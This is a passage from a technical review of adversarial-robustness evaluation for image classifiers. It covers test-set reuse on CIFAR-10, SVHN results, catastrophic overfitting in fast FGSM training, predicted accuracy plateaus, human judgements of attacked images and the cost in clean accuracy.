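$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{g^2},$$

where g is the true gain and d is the share of images on which the two models disagree. With disagreement on 6% of images, a gain of 2.64 points needs about 700 images and a gain of one point about 4,700. A gain of 0.38 points needs about 33,000, or 16,000 if the models disagree on only 3%. Computation is a smaller obstacle than labelling. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor for a WideResNet-28-10, so 16,000 images would take about 19 hours for each model of that size, and larger networks would take longer.

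Each image needs at least two labellers, who all follow the same written instructions and don't see any model's predictions. Small differences in how the images are selected can matter. According to the fitted lines, a model with 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 scores three points higher on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10.1, although both teams copied the same procedure. With about 2,000 images in each set, that difference is only about two standard errors, so it may be partly chance. It is still safer to compare two models on the same new images than to treat one model's drop from the old set to the new one as overfitting.

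Researchers who create a dataset can avoid the shift altogether by collecting more images than they need, splitting them at random and withholding one part for later. Recht and colleagues describe this as the ideal, but nobody did it for CIFAR-10. For existing datasets, the nearest substitute is to repeat Recht and colleagues' five-way split with adversarial training. This would require retraining every model and any image generator.

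The models must also be final before anyone sees the new images. CIFAR-10.1 has been public since 2018, so researchers could have used it to develop any of the later record models, even if few did. It would be better if researchers submitted their trained weights by a fixed date and the organisers then attacked the models on images they had kept private. RobustBench already collects weights from its entrants, so it could do this with little change to its rules. The organisers could still design an adaptive attack for each model after the deadline. They could then publish the images with the scores so that others can check the labels, but the next round of models would need a new set.

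## Repeat the comparison on SVHN and other datasets

If a method leads on CIFAR-10 only because researchers have adapted it to the 10,000 test images, the lead should disappear on a dataset that shares none of them. SVHN is convenient for this check because its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, so the same networks and attacks work on them. Its test set is also more than twice as large. A gain on both datasets is unlikely to come from test-set reuse, but a gain only on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret, because the method may suit photographs of objects better than digits or may need different settings on SVHN.

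### SVHN has no standard settings

RobustBench fixes the perturbation budget and the attack for its leaderboards, but none covers SVHN, so researchers who report SVHN results choose their own settings. *VanillaBench* lists 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet.

The table below shows how much these choices vary. It includes two studies of fast adversarial training, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) and *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022). For both, the table gives the scores of the ordinary models that each study trained with ten PGD steps for comparison. The last two rows come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), the source of the 70.69% model.

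| Work | Budget | Attack used for the score | Added training images | SVHN robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD | none | 75.3% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD | 531,131 real digits | 86.4% |
| Rice and colleagues, best checkpoint | 8/255 | PGD, 10 steps | none | 61.0% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 8/255 | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts, 1,000 test digits | none | 52.08% |
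| de Jorge and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | none | 74.76% |
| de Jorge and colleagues | 8/255 | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | none | 53.95% |
| Previous best, according to Wang, Pang and colleagues | 8/255 | AutoAttack | synthetic | 61.09% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 50 million synthetic | 64.01% |

Only a few of these scores can be compared. The 52.08% and 53.95% models have the same network (ResNet-18), budget, attack and number of epochs. The standard error on 1,000 digits is about 1.6 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The last two rows can also be compared with each other. The 61.0% and 61.09% models look equally good, but one was tested with ten-step PGD and the other with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, one of de Jorge's models scored 48.12% under 50-step PGD and 44.36% under AutoAttack. The budget matters even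 more, since halving it raised de Jorge's SVHN score by 21 points.

Low scores on SVHN also need careful interpretation. A model that gives the same answer for every image can beat the 10% it would get on CIFAR-10, because some digits are much more common in house numbers than others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ended up with five such models at a budget of 12/255, and each scored 18.50% with or without an attack. For smaller budgets on SVHN, they raised the budget gradually over the first five epochs to avoid this outcome, which they did not need to do on CIFAR-10.

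A new SVHN result is easiest to use if the researchers train the model without the additional training digits and test it with AutoAttack at 8/255 on all 26,032 test digits. They should also report a baseline that they trained in the same way.

### Gains from synthetic data on four datasets

Synthetic images provide the clearest example of a CIFAR-10 gain that carries over to other datasets. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) used them to raise the best CIFAR-10 score without outside photographs to 66.10%. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) also tested different mixtures of original and synthetic images on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Wang, Pang and colleagues later used a newer generator and reported better scores on four datasets, including TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with smaller pictures.

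| Dataset | Earlier score | New score | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.10% | 70.69% | 4.59 points | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.64% | 42.67% | 8.03 points | 12% |
| SVHN | 61.09% | 64.01% | 2.92 points | 8% |
| TinyImageNet | 26.66% | 31.30% | 4.64 points | 6% |

The newer models lead on all four datasets, which adaptation to CIFAR-10's test images cannot explain. The SVHN gain is about 760 digits and would be significant even if the two models disagreed on every test image. But the size of the gain varies widely across datasets, so the CIFAR-10 result is a better guide to the direction of the change on another dataset than to its size. The TinyImageNet row differs from the others because Gowal's group used a generator trained on ImageNet, so the usual argument for not counting synthetic images as extra data does not apply there.

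*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) proposes using a diffusion model's internal representations as well as its images. It reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 experiments cover 1, 20 and 50 million synthetic images, which helps to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data.

CIFAR-100 is a less independent check than SVHN or ImageNet. Its test images differ from CIFAR-10's but come from the same collection and are the same size, so a method could depend on some peculiarity of these small web photographs and still do well on both.

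Testing on a second dataset also doesn't make up for a weak attack, because a defence that masks gradients will probably do so on every dataset. MeanSparse's apparent gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both disappeared under an adaptive attack.

### One-step training collapses on SVHN

Fast adversarial training shows how much a single dataset can hide. Training with several PGD steps is slow because each step requires another gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, as large as the budget allows:

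$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

Researchers had largely given up on training with FGSM because the resulting models failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived it in *Fast is better than free* by starting the step from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%, and a slightly larger step raised it to 46.06%. Training took 12 minutes, compared with 83 hours for the original procedure of Mądry and colleagues on the same hardware.

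Wong and colleagues concluded that one-step training could be as effective as PGD training. Their results were less favourable to one-step training when both methods used the same modern schedule. With that schedule, seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% in 69 minutes. They also tested their method on MNIST and ImageNet, but not on SVHN.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did test it on SVHN. At 8/255, the method scored 45.10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% on SVHN. De Jorge and colleagues later compared a wider range of methods, all with ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255:

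| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 51.33% | 28.55% | 53.95% |
| PGD, two steps | 49.58% | 27.38% | 20.68% |
| GradAlign (FGSM with a penalty, explained below) | 48.14% | 25.80% | 43.85% |
| N-FGSM (FGSM after adding strong noise) | 48.12% | 26.46% | 45.63% |
| ZeroGrad (FGSM without the smallest gradients) | 47.08% | 25.87% | 35.93% |
| FGSM with a random start | 46.08% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
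| "Free" training (uses each gradient twice) | 46.03% | 24.32% | 0.01% |
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.26% |

The first seven methods are within 5.3 points of each other on CIFAR-10 but range from 54% to zero on SVHN. Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, because the collapsed random-start model classified 94.46% of clean SVHN digits correctly, compared with 89.67% for ten-step PGD.

Two-step PGD's results on SVHN varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.56 points over three seeds. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five models with two-step PGD and got an average of 47.28%, with a standard deviation of only 0.26. One successful run on SVHN is therefore not enough to show that a fast method is stable.

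### How the collapse happens

Wong and colleagues named the collapse catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually over many epochs. In one CIFAR-10 model that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

FGSM finds the worst allowed change only if the gradient points the same way everywhere within the budget. Suppose that moving an image 0, 3 and 8 levels along the FGSM direction gives losses of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. A single jump of 8 levels finds the highest of these losses. If the weights change so that the losses become 0.5, 4.0 and 0.3, the same jump misses the peak at 3 levels and ends where the loss is low. The model now does well on its training attacks, but a change of 3 levels fools it.

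Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this effect by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big].$$

Alignment is 1 when both gradients point the same way and near 0 when their directions are unrelated. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. This is gradient masking, though it arose during training rather than by design.

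The collapse also happened in a network with one layer of four filters. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When the researchers set this filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. The collapse therefore does not require a large network, although the researchers could not trace it to particular filters in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. It prevents the collapse on both datasets, but training takes about three times as long as with FGSM. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test sets, and the best value at 8/255 was 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 2.50 on SVHN. The SVHN result confirms that the idea works there, but doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 settings would have worked as well. De Jorge and colleagues could not find a good setting for GradAlign on SVHN with a larger network at budgets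 of 6/255 or more, though they say further tuning might help.

Researchers still disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the model to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but moving every pixel value by exactly the full budget, up or down. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety seems unnecessary. They argued that a random start helps by making the total change smaller, equivalent to about 7 levels per value instead of 8. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 scored 45.35% and FGSM with a random start scored 45.60%, which supports their explanation.

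N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It adds random noise of up to twice the budget, then takes a full FGSM step without bringing the result back inside the budget. Its changes are about 1.5 times as large overall as those of plain FGSM, yet it avoids the collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that a random start helps a model recover once a collapse begins. In its experiments, FGSM without a random start stayed robust if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews the later remedies and concludes that they do not adequately explain the mechanism.

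### Why CIFAR-10 hid the problem

The usual CIFAR-10 experiment happened to fall just inside the range where a random start works. With ResNet-18 and 30 epochs of training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start worked up to 9/255 but scored 0% at 10/255. De Jorge and colleagues found a lower limit on SVHN, where it scored 71.28% at 4/255 and 0.11% at 6/255.

Researchers could also have found the problem on CIFAR-10 by changing the network or the length of training. When de Jorge and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with WideResNet-28-10, the random-start method scored 0.00% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

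A sensible test of a new fast method therefore includes SVHN, budgets above and below 8/255, a larger network and a longer training run. Each resulting model needs testing with a multi-step attack, because accuracy under FGSM rises when the collapse happens.

### Changing the pixels but not the meaning

Ding and colleagues changed the images themselves and retrained the models, which shows how much robust accuracy depends on the data. In their paper, *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019), they made versions of CIFAR-10 with more extreme or more muted colours. For a pixel value x on a scale from 0 to 1, they used

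$$\hat x = \frac12 + \frac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

Setting p = 2 leaves the image unchanged, and higher settings push each pixel value towards 0 or 255. At p = 16, a value of 120 becomes 38 and 160 becomes 235. The gap between them grows from 40 to 197, but the attacker may still change each value by only 8.

| Version of CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
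|---|---|---|---|
| Muted, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| Original, p = 2 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| Stronger, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Very strong, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Between the original and the very strong version, robust accuracy almost doubled, while an ordinarily trained model lost only 2.1 points of clean accuracy. The cats and trucks in the images were still recognisable. Ding and colleagues also made the images brighter or darker, as a different camera setting might. This hardly affected clean accuracy but changed robust accuracy considerably.

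Pixel values close to 0 or 255 leave the attacker less room, because they can move in only one direction, but this does not explain the result. When Ding and colleagues let the attack go beyond the ends of the scale, robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 versions changed by at most 0.3 points. Greater distances between classes seemed a better explanation and did go along with higher robustness, but three versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes still differed. PGD left 91.3% of the model's predictions unchanged on one version and 98.6% on another.

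These results mean that 60% on SVHN and 60% on CIFAR-10 are not the same achievement. It is less clear from the study whether the ranking of methods also depends on the images, because most of it concerns a single defence, PGD training. In the one relevant comparison, a narrow network beat one four times as wide by 45.5% to 43.2% on the original images, but the wide network led by 79.4% to 75.5% at p = 16.

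Robust overfitting may explain the reversal. On the original images, the wide network scored 90.3% on attacked training images, more than twice its test score. With early stopping, it might have led on both versions.

A dataset can also be harder to classify but easier to defend. Ding and colleagues trained models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and on a version that kept only the outlines. With only outlines, clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy under adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

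### Larger images

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022) argues that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not generalise to larger ones. The researchers attacked undefended networks and trained a detector to recognise the attacked images from their Fourier spectra, which describe how much coarse and fine pattern each image contains.

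On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network every time, but the detector caught every attacked image. It wrongly flagged about 8% of unaltered images, assuming the test had equal numbers of attacked and unaltered ones. The detector missed 53% of the images from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network. On ImageNet, AutoAttack was easier to detect in larger images. The detector missed 11% of attacked images at 32 by 32 pixels and 4% at 64 by 64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong and that RobustBench might hold back defences that would work in practice.

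RobustBench, however, is meant to measure true robust accuracy, which also depends on small changes that are difficult to detect, so it does not matter whether a detector could recognise the particular images AutoAttack produces. The attacks were also not designed to evade the detector, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown that detectors usually fail against attackers who know about them.

The experiments give little evidence about how defences would rank on larger images, because none of the networks had a defence. They also show that detection can differ between datasets at the same resolution. At 32 by 32 pixels, the detector missed none of the AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10 but 11% of those on ImageNet.

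Andriushchenko and Flammarion provide more direct evidence by training the same fast defences on small and large images. The table gives robust accuracy under 50-step PGD.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.04% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| GradAlign | 47.58% | 42.08% | 30.5% | 20.3% |

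The random start keeps FGSM from collapsing on CIFAR-10, doesn't help it on SVHN and makes it worse on ImageNet. GradAlign beats the random start by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 42 points on SVHN. On ImageNet, GradAlign has no advantage over plain FGSM because there was no collapse to prevent.

De Jorge and colleagues found the opposite order for the first two methods on ImageNet at 6/255, where plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% and the random-start version reached 16.49%. They left out the image resizing during training, which might explain the reversal. It could also be chance, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion considered ImageNet training too computationally demanding to repeat over several seeds. A single ImageNet run is therefore not enough to confirm a CIFAR-10 gain or rule it out.

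## Compare the score with its ceiling and its cost

A gain on CIFAR-10 that passes the earlier checks is still hard to judge without knowing the highest attainable score. The rise from 71.07% to 73.71% closed 9% of the remaining gap if a perfect score is possible, but 14% if the maximum is 90%. Readers also need to know how much clean accuracy the model lost, because adversarial training usually lowers it. Researchers have estimated both the maximum score and the loss of clean accuracy, but the estimates depend on strong assumptions.

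### The predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues used a loss formula to divide computation between network size and training images, and the same formula predicts a limit. Its full version includes the quality of the synthetic images, measured by their FID, F:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

With unlimited parameters (N) and training images (D), only the last term remains. To convert loss (L) into robust accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their trained models: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L. The table applies both formulas to a network and a dataset of unlimited size.

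| FID of the synthetic images | Remaining loss | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6.79 (a generator stopped after 7 steps) | 0.67 | 76% |
| 1.65 (their best generator) | 0.56 | 84% |
| 0 (hypothetical) | 0.48 | 90% |

The predicted plateau of 90% therefore assumes perfect synthetic images. With the best generator they had, the plateau would be about 84%. These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack scores are usually about a point lower.

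Getting close to the plateau takes an enormous amount of computation because the exponents are so small. Halving the first two terms takes roughly 370 times as much, even if N and D grow in the best proportion. The 73.71% model used about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup>, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. According to the formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network with almost 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the network would score about 89%.

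This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest training run behind the formula used about 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, four billion times fewer than 10<sup>30</sup>. The plateau also depends on the type of formula. Another formula in the same paper, which treats data quality differently, gives a minimum loss of 0.52 with perfect images, for a plateau of about 87%. The paper's simplest method fits a power law to the lowest loss at each level of computation and has no plateau. For one of the better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, below the main formula's limit of 0.56 for those images. The training runs alone therefore cannot establish where the plateau is or whether there is one.

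### Other estimates of the limit

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate a limit from the images and labels instead. They started from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. This error is above zero whenever the same picture could belong to two classes, such as a blurry animal that might be a cat or a dog. Requiring robustness spreads each image's label over nearby images, which makes the classes overlap more. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy (one backed by a proof) above 67.49% at a budget of only 2/255.

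That limit is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard. A model that withstands every change of up to 8 levels also withstands every change of up to 2. If 67.49% were a limit for all classifiers, AutoAttack would have to have missed adversarial examples for at least 622 of the 7,371 images that the best model got right. Stronger attacks on ordinary adversarially trained models have typically found about ten more than AutoAttack.

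The more likely problem is the estimate of how the classes overlap. Zhang and Sun had to estimate the probability of every possible image from the available examples, which is very difficult with 3,072 values per image. They note that people disagree about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This disagreement is a good reason to expect some limit below 100%, but it doesn't support a limit as precise as 67.49%.

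Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used that disagreement directly. They took labels that many people had given to each CIFAR-10 test image and calculated

$$\text{label uncertainty} = 1 - p_{\text{label}} + p_{\text{other}},$$

where p<sub>label</sub> is the share of people who chose the official label and p<sub>other</sub> is the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 90% say "cat" and 10% say "dog", a picture labelled "cat" has an uncertainty of 0.2. A score near 2 means that nearly everyone disagrees with the official label.

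Leading models made their mistakes mostly on images with high uncertainty. Zhang and Evans used this to estimate a robustness limit at 8/255, and their estimate was much lower than earlier ones that ignored the labels. The limit applies only to classifiers that make at least a certain number of such mistakes on clean images, so it could rise as clean accuracy improves.

### When people misread the attacked images

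Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether changes within the 8/255 budget can alter what people see. They used the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, chose one of the ten classes for each attacked image and rated their confidence low or high. The three people then did the same for the original images.

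On average, the people chose the official label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, and GPT-4 did so for 1,160. If people would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000, or 90.46%. The estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> operations is based on this human level, which is very close to the predicted plateau.

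Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the official label, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the model gave the same wrong answer as most of the raters. For example, the attack had made one picture of a horse look like a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

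A 2023 study cited by Bartoldson and colleagues helps explain how such small changes can mislead people. In it, attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Faint patterns that people ignore can make an ordinary network fail, but an attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use, such as edges and textures. Invalid images may therefore become more common as models improve. They can also appear during adversarial training, where the ten-step attack turned one horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the model is still trained to label a horse.

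### Recalculating the score

Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 10,000 − 727 = 9,273. The model still has 7,371 correct answers, so its score rises from 73.71% to

$$\frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273} = 79.49\%.$$

The adjustment is large, but it depends on four raters, three of whom worked on the paper. Their ratings also define which images are valid, and no outside standard exists to check them against. The adjusted score would be 76.5% if the true number of invalid images were half the raters' count, and 82.7% if it were 50% higher than their count.

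The validity rule can err in either direction. Suppose an attacked image looks equally like a cat and a dog, and all four raters guess between the two. At least two of them will match the official label 69% of the time, so the image will usually count as valid.

However, some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on the originals, which implies they got at least a tenth of the originals wrong. The 2,629 images include 632 that the model misclassified without any attack, and AutoAttack normally leaves such images unaltered. Low resolution and the label errors described earlier could explain some of these cases. A stricter count would include only images that people recognised before the attack but not after it.

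The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack was designed to fool the network. Bartoldson and colleagues note that people might do worse against an attack designed for them. They also had no ratings for the 7,371 images that the model got right, so some of those may be invalid too.

Removing the 727 images as a standard correction would be unfair, because the 73.71% model got all of them wrong. Suppose the earlier 71.07% model got 200 of them right. Its score without the 727 images would be (7,107 − 200) / 9,273, or 74.49%, and the gap between the models would grow from 2.64 points to 5.00. For a fair comparison, people would need to judge the attacked images from each model separately, or the same images would have to be dropped for both models for reasons unrelated to either.

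No outside group appears to have repeated the study on CIFAR-10. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, but its participants judged whether an image had been altered, not what it showed. People can notice a change and still recognise the object.

A useful replication would recruit people with no stake in the result and show them attacked, unaltered and randomly altered images in mixed order. Bartoldson and colleagues have put some of their attacked images in an online quiz, so part of the material is already available.

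### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a model's clean accuracy but rarely compare it with that of an ordinarily trained model. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for the models on RobustBench. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at the usual budget have an average clean accuracy of 87.49%.

| Robust models | Compared with | Reference accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 98 | best ordinary model | 99.50% | 12.01 points |
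| Ten most robust | best ordinary model | 99.50% | 5.85 points |
| 96 with a match | same or similar architecture | 96.00% (median) | 7.59 points |
| 41 with an exact match | same architecture | 96.00% (median) | 7.92 points |

Readers should rely on the paper's tables, because some of its figure captions contradict them. According to one caption, for example, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy.

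The loss of 12 points is not the effect of adversarial training alone, because the best ordinary models can have newer designs and may have learned from huge outside image collections. Comparing models with matching architectures gives a better estimate of that effect, but 55 of the 96 matches are proxies, which use a related network's accuracy because none was published for the exact network.

Many of the leading models use WideResNet-70-16, for which the proxy is WideResNet-40-8, with 95.34% clean accuracy. WideResNet-28-10, which is also much smaller than WideResNet-70-16, reaches 96.0%, so the proxy probably makes the loss of clean accuracy look too small. The model with 70.69% robust accuracy has 93.25% clean accuracy, which is 2.09 points below WideResNet-40-8 and 2.75 below WideResNet-28-10.

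Using only exact matches barely changes the average, but the training data still differ. The reference accuracies come from older papers and public code, while the newest robust models also trained on millions of synthetic images. An ordinary model trained on the same images might exceed 96%, which would mean that robustness reduces accuracy by more than this comparison shows. Measuring the loss properly would require training both kinds of model on the same data, with settings tuned separately for each.

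Even so, robust models lose less clean accuracy than they used to. Robust CIFAR-10 models published in 2020 averaged 84.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 91.42%. Robust accuracy rose over the same period, so researchers were not simply trading one for the other.

*VanillaBench* deliberately does not combine the two accuracies into a single score, on the grounds that doing so would hide information. Their relative importance depends on how often attacks occur, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an ordinary model gets 96% of clean images right and fails on every attacked one, and that all errors are equally harmful. If a share q of images is attacked, the 73.71% model has the higher overall accuracy when

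$$93.68(1-q) + 73.71q > 96(1-q),$$

which is true once q exceeds about 3%. For a model with the average scores of the 98, 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust, the threshold is about 14%.

The same calculation applies to a new method. Replacing the last layer of the 73.71% model, as described earlier, raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8. Even if the gain survives an adaptive attack, the change improves overall accuracy only when more than about 44% of images are attacked. Readers can't work out this threshold if a paper reports only the robust gain.

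### Whether the benchmark is still worth using

After a decade of work, the best model still fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack. Rando and colleagues treat this slow progress as a warning for research on language models. The CIFAR-10 problem clearly defines what the attacker may do and what counts as success, and it uses a small model that anyone can study. Attacks on language models usually have none of these advantages, and an attacker can write any prompt while people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. If researchers struggle with the simple problem and often evaluate their defences badly, they have little reason to expect faster progress on the harder one.

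Rando and colleagues defend work on small, precise problems because researchers can measure progress on them and build on earlier results. They also discuss the view that researchers should leave the simple problem behind, since real attackers do not limit themselves to changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. They regard robustness to small changes as necessary for real security, but not sufficient.

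The invalid images complicate that argument, because a classifier that labelled every image as people do would still be marked wrong on a horse altered to look like a dog. A perfect score therefore cannot be necessary for security. But if the human study is roughly right, invalid images account for only 727 of the best model's 2,629 failures. People can still recognise the other 1,902, so there is still plenty of room for real improvement.

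RobustBench's maintainers also argue that robust models are useful for other purposes, citing research on transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task), on making a model's decisions easier to interpret, and on resisting kinds of change absent from training. These are good reasons to study robust models, but they do not show that a model with 74% robust accuracy is more useful in these ways than one with 71%. Researchers who claim such a benefit should measure it directly.

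One recent study found no sign that classifiers with higher robustness scores agree more with people about what an image shows. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers strongly disagreed, and sixty people chose between the two classes. The four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people about half the time, no better than chance, although the majority choice of the other people matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

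Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that were not used to make the images, because images designed to expose a model's mistakes are a harsh test of that model. These 17 models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, though a study of only 17 models could have missed a weak relationship. The result does not contradict the models' robustness scores, because the images were not small alterations of photographs. But it is a reason not to assume that a higher score makes a model see more as people do.

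Other researchers want to change what the attacker may do. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) argues that no single budget can separate harmless changes from those that alter an image's true label. Two changes can have the same largest pixel difference even if only one alters what the picture shows, so a budget low enough to exclude the harmful change would also exclude the harmless one. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise call for attacks that produce only valid images. Such attacks need a reliable way to recognise a valid image, and if a neural network makes that decision, an attacker may be able to fool it too.

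MultiRobustBench instead evaluates CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including stretched images, shifted colours and changes to JPEG compression. One leaderboard ranks models by their average performance and another by their worst case. These rankings can reveal that a defence resists small pixel changes but fails when the colours shift, a weakness the usual score would not show.

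A broader test also has drawbacks. The average depends on which attacks the organisers include and how much weight each one gets. Some of the attacks are less well studied, so they are more likely to leave a model's weaknesses undetected. The test images still come from CIFAR-10, so adding attacks doesn't address test-set reuse.

The right test depends partly on the purpose of the research. Rando and colleagues distinguish between studying real security problems and advancing scientific understanding, and want papers to state which goal they are pursuing. A paper on a new training method can reasonably use the 8/255 score, because it allows a precise comparison with earlier methods. A paper that claims to protect a deployed system needs to test the attacks that system is likely to face and report how much ordinary accuracy its users would lose.
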